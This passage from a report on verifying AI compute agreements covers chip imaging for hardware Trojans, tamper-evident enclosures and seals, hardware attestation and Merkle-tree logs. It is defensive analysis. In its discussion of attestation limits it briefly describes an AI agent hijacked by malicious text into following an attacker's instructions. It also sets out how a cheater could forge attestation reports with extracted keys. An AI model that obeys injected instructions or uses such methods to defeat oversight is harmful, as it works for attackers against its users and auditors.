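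Software then joins thousands of small images into a map and compares it with the design. Taking the images could be slow. If the processor measures 800 square millimeters and the laboratory needs one pixel for every 5 nanometers (billionths of a meter), one layer fills 3.2 × 10¹³ pixels. A microscope that records 10 million pixels per second would need 37 days to image that layer, and 30 such microscopes would need about a year to image one layer of each of 300 chips. Faster instruments would shorten this, but laboratory time may limit the sample size before the price of the chips does.

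Dismantling a chip also destroys evidence that could help settle a dispute. If the laboratory reports an alteration, the developer may blame dirt, a processing mistake or a dishonest technician. To make such disputes less likely, two laboratories could each test half the sampled chips while the developer's observers watch.

### What electron microscopes have caught and missed

In one of the few public tests of this method, a team in Germany led by Endres Puschner and Steffen Becker looked for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* described their work in 2023. They used four chips that their colleague Thorben Moos had designed during his doctoral research, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometer generations (smaller numbers mean denser circuits). Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos changed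 the design files instead, and the others searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

The team compared the images with the files one standard cell at a time. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits, each carrying out a simple logical operation, that designers combine in large numbers to make a chip. The software found 37 of the 40 changes, including all those on the three older generations. It missed three on the 28 nanometer chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. It also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, which Puschner called a very good rate.

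That rate would be a much bigger problem for an accelerator. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. If such a chip had a billion standard cells and the software wrongly flagged the same proportion, each chip would produce about 330,000 false alarms, and a sample of 300 would produce about 100 million. The auditors could dismiss many of them by ignoring cells that also look odd on other specimens, but they would then miss a real change if somebody had made it to every chip.

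The Bochum team hoped that cleaner rooms and better microscopes would catch the changes it had missed. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to see whether poor image quality had caused the misses. They focused on vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. They then compared cells of the same width but different functions and scored each pair by the share of dots that matched, so a pair with 12 of 16 dots matching would score 0.75.

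The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.5 for the 28 nanometer chip, so the newer chip's cells look more alike. Five pairs of cells on that chip had identical patterns. The 90 and 40 nanometer chips had one such pair each, and the 65 nanometer chip had none. Most of the identical pairs were logical opposites. For example, an inverter, which swaps 1s and 0s, can look the same from behind as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged.

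With this method Dorschel and colleagues found all of the original changes, including those that the first team had missed, though they got more false alarms on the 65 nanometer chip. A careful attacker would choose changes that are hard to see, which Moos had not tried to do. As an example of such an attack, the researchers swapped two inverters and buffers in a 28 nanometer design of a small open-source processor. The altered processor treated every program as having the highest level of access, which would let ordinary software read protected keys. They didn't manufacture the chip, but their analysis indicates that images like those in the data set would not reveal the swap.

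Dorschel and colleagues propose that designers avoid every cell that has an identical-looking opposite. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Banning nine types of cell from the 28 nanometer design increased the chip's area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by only 0.022 percent. This only helps with future designs, so the auditors of an existing data center would have to inspect whatever cells its accelerators contain.

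They also predict that cells will become harder to tell apart as features shrink further. Their evidence comes from a single 28 nanometer chip, and a different cell library might behave differently. But leading accelerators are several generations beyond 28 nanometers, so a success rate measured on these small chips probably overstates what a laboratory could achieve on a leading accelerator today.

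Some changes don't alter the layout. Manufacturers control how silicon conducts electricity by adding traces of other elements, a process called doping. Huang cites work from 2013 on Trojans that change only the doping of existing transistors, and says that electron microscopes, X-rays and infrared cameras would mostly miss them. Dorschel and colleagues are slightly more hopeful because special electron microscopy can reveal differences in doping, but they expect using it across an entire chip to be costly and difficult.

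### A trusted design and the right firmware

Both of these studies assumed the design files were trustworthy. For an accelerator, the company that designed it would have to supply the files, which contain some of its most valuable secrets. If that company is helping the cheater, or if someone altered the files before production, the comparison will show nothing wrong.

Comparing specimens with one another avoids the need for a reference and works well if someone altered only a few hundred chips, but it can't reveal a change that every chip shares. To find such a change, the auditors would have to work out from the images what the circuits do and compare the result with the designers' source code. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to its source code among the remaining research challenges. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out a flaw in the source code itself.

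Images of the circuits also reveal little about firmware, the low-level software that runs on a chip's internal control processors. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that an Nvidia GPU has between 10 and 40 of these small processors, some of which control access to its memory. Bad firmware could make an accelerator with flawless circuits misreport its work.

Auditors could copy the firmware from each sampled accelerator before dismantling it and compare its hash with that of an approved version. They should read the storage directly where possible, because compromised firmware could return a copy of the approved version instead of itself. The result would apply only to the moment of copying, since the firmware could be changed afterwards. An update could reach 100,000 installed chips in an afternoon and would take far less work than altering their circuits.

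### Looking inside without destroying the chip

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared light with a wavelength between 1,000 and 1,100 nanometers. Huang used this to photograph chips from behind while they were still attached to their circuit boards. He used a digital camera without its infrared filter and a pair of infrared lamps. His images of one test chip, a touchscreen controller from older iPhones, clearly showed its memory blocks and other large structures.

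The images couldn't show individual logic cells. Each pixel in the best one covered about 1.1 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter), close to the limit for that wavelength, while a logic cell on a 28 nanometer chip is about 0.8 micrometers tall. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) describes lenses that improve resolution, made from a half-sphere of silicon pressed against the chip. The paper still calls it "extremely challenging" to get enough resolution and speed to verify a layout this way.

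Huang suggests combining infrared images with a self-test that the chip runs on its own circuits. A Trojan could defeat the test by returning the expected answers, but if the test is complicated enough, the circuits needed to fake them should be large enough to photograph. Huang's rough calculation for a 28-nanometer chip supports this, but nobody appears to have shown it on an accelerator.

Infrared imaging has the advantage of letting auditors check a very large sample. Inspectors could photograph 25,900 accelerators without destroying any, although they would have to remove the coolers first and the package must leave the back of the silicon exposed. They would have a good chance of finding ten counterfeit chips with the wrong layout, but almost no chance of finding ten chips with two swapped cells.

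The X-rays in airport scanners pass almost straight through silicon and show little more than the size of a chip and its wires. Ptychography uses much more powerful X-rays to map the transistors without damaging the chip. Researchers demonstrated it in 2017 at the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. Dorschel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that X-ray methods still either need such a machine or lack resolution. Auditors might use one for a few disputed chips, but not for a sample of thousands. It would suit disputed chips because a second laboratory could then examine the same chips.

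### What a clean sample rules out

If the auditors dismantle 300 of the invented developer's accelerators and find nothing wrong, they can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1,000 of the listed chips have a change that the laboratory would recognize. This helps support the claim about training runs, because 1,000 altered chips would need most of a year to pass the declaration threshold.

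The sample gives much weaker support to the claim about fine-tuning. A job of 7 × 10²² operations, like the forbidden fine-tuning considered earlier, would take 100 altered chips about 20 days, and the sample would probably have missed all of them. A single altered chip that leaks an encryption key might be enough to invalidate the claim about stolen weights, and no affordable sample could be relied on to find one chip in 100,000.

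Destructive testing is therefore most useful against crude or widespread tampering, such as counterfeit chips or a bad delivery. Even then, the results apply to the remaining 99,700 accelerators only as of the day the sample was drawn.

### Enclosures that record or respond to opening

The developer can put chips in enclosures to protect them after the draw. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a record if someone opens it, and a tamper-responsive one also responds, for example by deleting the chip's keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-responsive enclosure that would wipe the private key and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

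Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, where the aim is to discover cheating. Auditors need an enclosure that also responds to tampering, for example by destroying the accelerator, when they want to prevent future misuse or when opening the enclosure would expose a secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly argues for tamper-evident assurance, like the IAEA's, over trying to make hardware tamper-proof. A destructive response is expensive when triggered by mistake. If this happened to one enclosure in a thousand each year, the invented developer would lose 100 accelerators annually, worth $3 million at the assumed price.

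Tamper-evident enclosures usually detect an opening electrically. A thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls, and a circuit continuously measures its capacitance, or ability to store charge. A drill that cuts or moves the conductor changes the reading. Other designs measure the resistance of a wire mesh or the way radio waves travel inside the box. Petrie and Aarne mention a radio prototype, but researchers had tested it only against metal probes. The sensors need a battery because an attacker could otherwise cut the power before opening the box.

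An enclosure can also serve as its own PUF. The electronics derive a key from the electrical properties of the walls and use it to encrypt the data inside. If someone drills through a wall while the power is off, the properties change and nobody can recover the key. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* therefore proposes that the same circuit switch to continuous monitoring once the key is ready, and delete the key if it detects tampering.

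Small enclosures of this kind are already on sale. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

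Accelerators are harder to enclose than cryptographic devices because they produce much more heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls. One idea is to force the air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. Another is to keep the cooling liquid in a closed loop inside the box and transfer its heat at the wall.

A single enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design, but chips fail and technicians need to replace them. If a rack holds 72 accelerators and each has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, there is a 2.5 percent chance that none fails that year. Every repair gives someone a legitimate reason to open the enclosure. The developer could install spare accelerators and leave the broken ones in place, which Petrie and Aarne compare to the spare memory in solid-state drives.

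Enclosures for AI servers remain a research problem. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing tamper-proof enclosures among the open challenges. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May 2026 meeting held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes a need for enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least detect and record them. One speaker, Shahin Tajik, presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of AI hardware.

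Seals are simpler and available now. An inspector puts one across the lid of a server and later checks whether it is intact. Petrie and Aarne report that people can apparently break certain Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could break the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without detection.

The argument depends on how reliably the attacker can restore a seal. Suppose someone opens 1,000 of the 12,500 servers and leaves a visible trace on one seal in ten. Inspectors who examine 300 seals at random have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one trace. If the attacker opens only ten servers, the chance falls to about 2 percent. In both cases, the chance is zero if the attacker has bought the same seals and practiced until they can restore them without a trace.

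### Guards, cameras and chips that stay untrusted

Unannounced visits alone do little to fill these gaps. If inspectors come on 12 random days a year and an alteration takes one day, they have about a 3 percent chance of being there that day. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install cameras when they count the chips, mainly to make sure declared chips don't leave the building. Data centers usually have cameras already, but the developer controls them and could edit the footage. The auditors would need their own cameras, or at least a way to detect missing or altered recordings.

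Cankaya's proposal, which is meant for rival governments, goes further. It calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, of everyone who enters or leaves, and of each device they touch inside. The guards might come from several countries or backgrounds so that they also watch one another. Seals, PUFs and cameras add protection, but Cankaya doubts that any of them will fully protect unguarded hardware from a very capable state in the near future, if ever.

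The plan also treats any digital chip as untrusted, "even if inspected", unless the side relying on it made the chip at home. Cankaya's reasons include hardware Trojans that change only a chip's doping, as well as the history of nuclear arms control. Researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of an arms agreement could trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude most of today's leading accelerators for both the United States and China, because they are made in Taiwan.

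The AAL-4 list puts more weight on hardware attestation and destructive tests. It doesn't mention guards or cameras, although its "continuous automated and manual monitoring of all risk-relevant systems" could include them. Cankaya's guards and inspectors would check that the equipment is installed and wired correctly, but would not examine silicon in depth.

The better approach depends on whom the auditors suspect. A company acting alone would have trouble getting a chip factory to alter its accelerators. It would be more likely to buy counterfeits, hide chips or tamper with a server in its own building, and sampling, seals and cameras work reasonably well against these. A government that can give orders to a chip maker could use swapped cells or altered doping, and the imaging experiments give little reason to think a laboratory would notice the change. For a treaty between such governments,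 Cankaya's objection is hard to answer with a larger sample or a better microscope.

Guards don't solve that problem either, since they can't see a flaw that was in the chip when it arrived. Cankaya would instead have each side run its own computers and check the other's results, so the agreement never depends on a chip both must trust. Both sides would still need to inspect the parts that connect these computers, but those could be simple. An optical splitter, for example, copies the light in one glass fiber into two, and in its simplest form is strands of glass fused together. Inspectors can check it under a microscope, or take it to a laboratory at short notice and put in a replacement.

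## Hardware attestation: what a chip can prove about itself

In hardware attestation, a chip reports its identity and software, and signs each report with a private key that the chip's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Brundage and his co-authors include attestation in their AAL-4 list, but Cankaya's plan never relies on an accelerator's reports about itself. Auditors who dismantle 300 accelerators learn about those chips' circuits as they were on the day of the inspection. With attestation, they could check all 100,000 every few minutes, and the reports would cover firmware and software that a microscope can't show. But they would have to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

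### The roles in an attestation

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for attestation. It is an informational guide, not a standard, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The table applies the RFC's roles to an audit of the invented developer.

| Role | Task | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its hardware and software | A server at Site B |
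| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a written policy | The auditors' own computer |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The lead auditor, or a service that holds the key to encrypted weights |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure its software and protect its signing key | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes that acceptable software should produce | The chip maker for firmware; the auditors for the inference program |

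Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways of passing the messages. In the passport model, a server obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to others. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the server's evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The background-check model suits an audit better, because the auditors receive the signed evidence itself and can examine it again if a dispute arises.

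### One server, from the factory to the signed report

Suppose a server at Site B has eight accelerators and runs one of the developer's smaller models, with 200 billion weights that take up 400 gigabytes. The developer has packed the operating system, the accelerator driver, the inference program and a filter for dangerous requests into a single file, called an image. The auditors examined the image in March and recorded its SHA-256 hash as an approved value. In June they want to know whether the server is running that image.

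At the factory, the maker gives each chip its own private key and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Nvidia fuses keys onto its H100 chips during manufacture. Makers typically sign each chip's certificate with an intermediate key, and certify the intermediate key with a root key that they guard more closely. Auditors who have the root's public key can check the whole chain of certificates, down to a single chip.

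When the server starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in permanent memory hashes the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system, and the chain can continue up to the inference program. A tampered program could hide its own tampering once it was running, but by then the previous program has already signed the hash or stored it out of reach. Nothing hashes the code in permanent memory, so the auditors have to trust its maker.

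The auditors now send the server a nonce, a random number they have never used before. The server adds the stored hashes, signs the whole message with the chip's key and sends it back. If the nonce is correct, the server can't have replayed a report from March. A signed timestamp could serve the same purpose, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own.

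The auditors' computer checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the maker's root key, and confirms that the maker hasn't revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes with the approved values. For an accelerator, Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results as separate entries, so an auditor can see whether a problem is in a certificate, the driver or the start-up firmware.

The processor and the eight accelerators have separate keys and produce separate reports. The processor can collect the accelerators' reports and send them with its own. Intel offers a combined check in which its service verifies the processor's report and forwards the accelerator's report to Nvidia.

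A successful check can also release the keys that decrypt a model. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a protected inference server whose image hash must be on a register before the owner's key service releases any production keys. The server also has remote login and the administrator's command line disabled, so staff can't easily change the program after the check. The invented developer could keep its weights encrypted and have the key service decrypt them only for servers running an approved image, but it could still keep an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

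The hash of the image doesn't cover the weights if they are in a separate file. To include them, the approved program would have to hash the 400 gigabytes as it loaded them and add the result to the evidence. At two gigabytes per second, that would take a little over three minutes each time the server starts.

### What a matching report covers

If every value matches, a certified key signed the report after the auditors sent their challenge. If nobody has extracted that key, the report came from a genuine chip, and the server started with the approved image. This is direct evidence that the tested model is in use with its safeguards on. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running is technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful, since developers also want to know whether an insider has swapped or altered a model.

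The evidence is stronger if the program runs in a trusted execution environment, which encrypts its memory and keeps other software out. Vendors sell this protection, together with attestation, as confidential computing. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers protection on its three latest generations of accelerators, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that the protection is meant to hold even against someone who controls all the surrounding software. The same technology could let outsiders evaluate a model without seeing its weights.

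Attestation doesn't cover what people do with the approved program. The hash would be the same whether the model was answering questions about cooking or writing messages for an influence campaign. A similar gap weakens the evidence on fine-tuning. If the auditors approve a general-purpose fine-tuning program, its hash will be the same whether the training data contains recipes or instructions for growing pathogens. The auditors could approve only programs that also hash their training data, but somebody would still have to inspect the data.

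An approved program may also have faults. If the auditors overlooked a flaw in the filter, all 12,500 servers could run it and still return perfect reports. *AI Identity* gives the example of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, that has read malicious text and begun following an attacker's instructions. The protected environment continues to run the agent because its code hasn't changed. A developer might also hide a forbidden function in code that looks harmless. Baker and colleagues list how to check what a workload really does, when it may be disguised, as an open research problem.

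A fresh signature doesn't guarantee fresh measurements. Suppose the server started on Monday, an attacker used a bug to change the running program on Wednesday, and the auditors sent a challenge on Friday. The report would contain Friday's nonce and the hashes recorded on Monday, so it would match the values the auditors expected even though the program had changed.

The developer could also restart the server with a forbidden program in the evening and restore the approved image before the next morning's challenge. More frequent challenges would make this difficult. If the auditors challenged each of the 12,500 servers every ten minutes, they would receive 1.8 million reports a day, which ordinary computers could check automatically. The auditors would have to investigate missing reports as well as incorrect ones.

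Auditors can't learn anything about an undeclared server from these reports, even if every declared server returns a good one. A declared server might also forward its challenge to a clean machine elsewhere, like the empty box at Site C. Auditors can time the answers to set an upper limit on how far away the clean machine is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a network of several dozen servers that would measure how quickly a chip returns a signed response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most about 150 kilometers from the server that challenged it.

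The paper cites an estimate that the network would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The network could show that an accelerator had not gone abroad, but not whether it was at Site B or in a warehouse next door. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracted the chip's key could fake its location too.

### Trusting the maker, its keys and its firmware

A certificate is only as reliable as the factory process behind it. Some manufacturers generate keys outside the chip and copy them in. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the key must then exist unencrypted somewhere, perhaps in a secure part of another chip, or perhaps protected only by a building's locked doors. Generating the key inside the chip reduces the risk of copying, but the manufacturer still has to stop anyone from adding their own public key to the list it certifies.

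One company can fill three of the roles in the table in today's accelerator market. For the external security chips used to attest some of its devices, Nvidia supports only certificates that lead back to its own root. It also signs and hosts the reference values and runs a verification service. If that service is unavailable, Intel returns no result for a combined check, so auditors could mistake an ordinary outage for a developer's refusal to answer. Auditors can run Nvidia's verification software on their own machines, but they still depend on Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

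The developer can't create a valid certificate on its own, but a dishonest chipmaker could help by certifying a key that belongs to no real chip or by approving firmware that misreports what it has loaded. Nvidia also collects the internet addresses of the service's users and the unique identities of their accelerators. A foreign government might object to an American company holding what amounts to a partial inventory of its data centers.

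Matching firmware hashes show that a chip has loaded the maker's official version, but auditors still need to know what that version does. It can also be unclear what a measurement covers. For example, a user posted the question *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on Nvidia's developer forum.

Firmware flaws have undermined some commercial protections. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the processor's updatable low-level instructions. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode on a machine protected by SEV-SNP. For 2024, the timeline lists two attacks on Intel's TDX, TDXdown and Heckler, and another attack that extracted model weights from a protected environment.

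Makers can often fix such flaws with an update, so auditors need a current list of acceptable versions and must reject reports from older ones. Some flaws may require new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that if cryptographers break a method built into the circuits, the owner has to replace the chip.

### What physical access can defeat

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on servers that use DDR5, a current type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker needs physical access to install a device that observes traffic between the processor and memory. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

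The researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines that still had trusted status. They also used extracted keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for accelerators, which let AI workloads run outside it. The disclosure came weeks after those of Battering RAM and WireTap, two other attacks on protected environments.

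SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. That may be tolerable for many of their customers, who rent computers from a cloud company and mostly fear hackers or a curious administrator. The cloud company has little to gain from opening its own servers to spy on them. In an AAL-4 audit, however, the party under suspicion owns the servers, employs the technicians and can work on a machine for months. The hypothetical developer has $3 billion of accelerators, so the price of a $1,000 device would not deter it.

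With one server's key, the developer could run any program on that server and sign a report containing the approved hash, and the auditors would see nothing unusual. The auditors can limit the damage by choosing which keys to accept. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a verifier can trust a list of individual devices instead of everything a manufacturer has certified. If the auditors accept only the keys in their inventory and require a report from every server, a developer needs 1,000 keys to fake reports from 1,000 servers.

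The developer would probably have to open most of those servers, which seals and cameras could help expose. In the earlier example, inspectors who checked a sample of seals would probably notice if 1,000 servers had been opened, but not if only ten had. The 80 accelerators in ten servers could complete the forbidden fine-tuning job of 7 × 10²² operations in about 25 days, so these checks together still don't settle the claim about fine-tuning.

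The program of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) includes the questions of how to make attestation more robust to physical access and compromised firmware, and how to design protected systems so that attacks cause "detectable failure rather than silent compromise".

### Models that fill several terabytes

The developer's main model takes up two terabytes. An H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them, or more than three of the developer's servers. The protected environment has to include all of these chips and the links between them, or someone could read or change the data as it moved from one chip to another.

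In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeated an earlier finding that confidential computing did not yet support work spread across several accelerators. *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly described current systems as typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up multiple terabytes.

Newer hardware has made the April statement out of date, at least for work that fits in one rack. In January 2026, Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators and 36 processors. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every data connection among them. Nvidia describes it as the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack, and says on its product page that it is in full production. According to AgentWiki, the accelerators have 20.7 terabytes of memory in total, about ten times the size of the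 developer's main model. Nvidia claims that the encryption barely slows the rack down.

Attestation also has to cover the connecting equipment. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends it to the switch that joins the accelerators and to several network cards. For one card, the certificates contain a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and a separate hash of the firmware that runs afterwards.

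A large training run still needs many racks. The 20,000 accelerators at Site C would fill about 278 racks of this size. In a June 2026 conference talk on Nvidia's plans for confidential computing across several machines, two of the company's engineers listed binding separate components into a single trusted system as an open problem (Nertney and Gilson, 2026). The auditors need to know that the 108 processors and accelerators that responded are genuine and are all in the same rack. Otherwise, a clean chip elsewhere could respond in place of one doing forbidden work.

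These advances don't help with accelerators the developer already owns. Baker and colleagues warn that owners may have to replace insecure chips. Replacing all 100,000 chips would cost the hypothetical developer about $3 billion at the assumed price, so a company-wide check would probably have to wait until the developer was buying new hardware anyway.

### Chips designed for governance

Commercial attestation mainly protects the customer's data. Some researchers have instead designed hardware for auditors and governments. In the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) design, a separate chip called the guarantee processor sits beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor, which can record, encrypt or block it.

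*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how guarantee processors could count the operations in a training run and identify the training data by its hashes. They could also support negative claims, such as that an accelerator did no forbidden work, by accounting for everything the accelerator did. Scher and Thiergart add that a guarantee processor could save snapshots of the accelerator's memory and compare them with the work the developer declared.

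The guarantee processors could catch the developer that split a training run into two sessions of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, each below the threshold of 10²⁵. At the end of the first session, they would sign a record linking that total to the saved weights. When the accelerators loaded those weights a month later, the count would resume from 9 × 10²⁴ and soon pass the threshold. The method also has to avoid counting the same operation twice when thousands of accelerators combine their results.

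A guarantee processor could be much simpler than an accelerator, and people who distrust one another could study its design. FlexHEG's designers recommend basing it on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for security chips. A factory might be able to make it with older, coarser circuits, like those on which the Bochum researchers detected every change. But it would have to keep up with the accelerator's traffic, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of how much it would slow the accelerator.

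Other designs put the controls inside the accelerator. One spreads 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Each block counts down an allowance and disables its part of the chip when the allowance runs out, unless it receives a new signed license. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no enclosure protects them.

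The H100 also has counters that track operations and data traffic. Adapting them would be the cheapest option, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are accessible through the firmware, so a determined cheat might alter the readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests using the counters for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and guarantee processors for international agreements.

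An audit needs the counting but not the power to switch chips off. Whoever controlled the licenses could shut down another country's data centers, which many governments would probably find unacceptable, according to the paper. FlexHEG's designers suggest requiring approval from all or most of a group of governments, which would make it harder for any one of them to abuse the power.

None of these designs is ready to use. The paper rates FlexHEG as requiring research and development, its category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. FlexHEG's designers are confident some version is feasible, but warn that early ones may have weaker security and support only simple rules. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The paper's April 2026 rating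 suggests progress has been slower.

Features built into new accelerators would take longer. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If chip makers started in October 2026, the features would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

### Cheap evidence, and why rival governments may reject it

The case for attestation is strong in an ordinary audit of a company. Suitable hardware is on sale, and developers have their own reasons to buy it. Once auditors have set up the list of approved values, each additional check costs almost nothing. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could eventually give smaller margins of error than any other kind of technical evidence.

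Attestation also makes cheating harder to organize. An administrator at the hypothetical developer could otherwise replace a model or switch off a filter remotely, but with attestation they would need a flaw in the protected software, help from the chip maker, or physical access to the servers.

Rival governments have less reason to rely on hardware attestation, and they would distrust it for different reasons. Chinese auditors checking an American developer that uses Nvidia accelerators would have to trust certificates and firmware from a company subject to American law. American auditors checking the same accelerators in China might trust Nvidia but would worry that the building's owner had opened the servers and extracted the keys. If a Chinese company made the accelerators, the American auditors would be the ones with reason to distrust the supplier.

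Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice someone makes about it. A rival government could reasonably refuse to rely on a sound chip because it has no way to confirm that the chip is sound.

*AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that signed reports from hardware inside a data center controlled by an adversary are likely to be insufficient on their own against a state, and that external measurements would probably be more robust against some kinds of manipulation. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced governments. Baker and colleagues include on-chip features among their six layers of evidence, but they want the other layers to be largely independent, so that a single successful attack doesn't defeat them all.

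Attestation needs independent checks because someone with a stolen key can forge reports that look exactly like genuine ones. Two governments drafting an agreement could therefore assume that every report from one site is false and ask what else would expose a violation. For example, Site C might return perfect reports for an approved inference program while its 20,000 accelerators train an undeclared model. The governments would then need contradicting evidence from a network tap, a power meter or a witness.

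## Keeping logs that cannot be altered unseen

Auditors need to compare chip reports and inspections with the developer's own account of what its machines were doing. Much of that account is in logs, which record events such as the start of a training job or the copying of a file. An administrator can usually edit an ordinary log. The AAL-4 list calls for tamper-evident logs, in which any edit causes a mismatch that auditors can find.

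### From a hash chain to a tree

A hash chain is the simplest log of this kind. The logging machine hashes the first entry, joins the result to the second entry, hashes the two together, and repeats this for every new entry. If X(i) is entry number i and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, the value after each entry is

C(i) = hash(C(i − 1) ‖ X(i)).

Each value depends on all the entries so far. If an administrator changes entry 3 in a log of eight, C(3) through C(8) all change. But the administrator can recalculate those six values and produce a chain that looks valid. Auditors will notice only if they have kept the original C(8), which is 32 bytes long, somewhere the administrator can't reach.

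Checking a hash chain also takes a lot of data, because auditors can't skip entries. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the example of a log with 80 million entries. A hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one randomly chosen entry was in the log. Their prototype, which arranged the hashes in a tree, needed about 3 kilobytes.

The prototype was based on a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, is left. If a log has eight records with hashes A to H, then AB is the hash of A joined to B, ABCD is the hash of AB joined to CD, and so on.

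| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | ABCDEFGH |
| Groups of four | ABCD, EFGH |
| Pairs | AB, CD, EF, GH |
| Single records | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |

Changing any record changes the root. The developer signs the root together with the number of records and gives both to the auditors.

### Two proofs on a log of eight records

Suppose record 6 describes a job that started at Site C, and the auditors want to confirm that it is in the log. The developer sends them the record and three hashes: E, GH and ABCD. The auditors then take four steps:

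1. They hash the record to get F.
2. They combine E and F to get EF.
3. They combine EF and GH to get EFGH.
4. They combine ABCD and EFGH to get a root, and compare it with the one the developer signed.

If the roots match, the record is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof. If the developer had changed the record, F would be different and so would the root.

The other proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the log had six records on Monday and eight on Tuesday. Monday's root was the hash of ABCD joined to EF. On Tuesday the developer sends the auditors ABCD, EF and GH. They combine ABCD with EF, which should give Monday's root. They then combine EF with GH and combine ABCD with the result, which should give Tuesday's root.

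Because the auditors used the same ABCD and EF in both calculations, the first six records must be the same on both days. If someone had altered record 3 on Monday night, ABCD would have changed, and no single value of it would produce both Monday's root and Tuesday's. The auditors don't need to see any records and only have to keep Monday's root.

The proofs stay small as the log grows, because doubling the number of records adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of 2³⁰ records, about a billion, an inclusion proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A hash chain of the same length would need about 16 gigabytes on average. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling show in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that a proof of growth needs at most one hash more than an inclusion proof, so it would take up at most 992 bytes.

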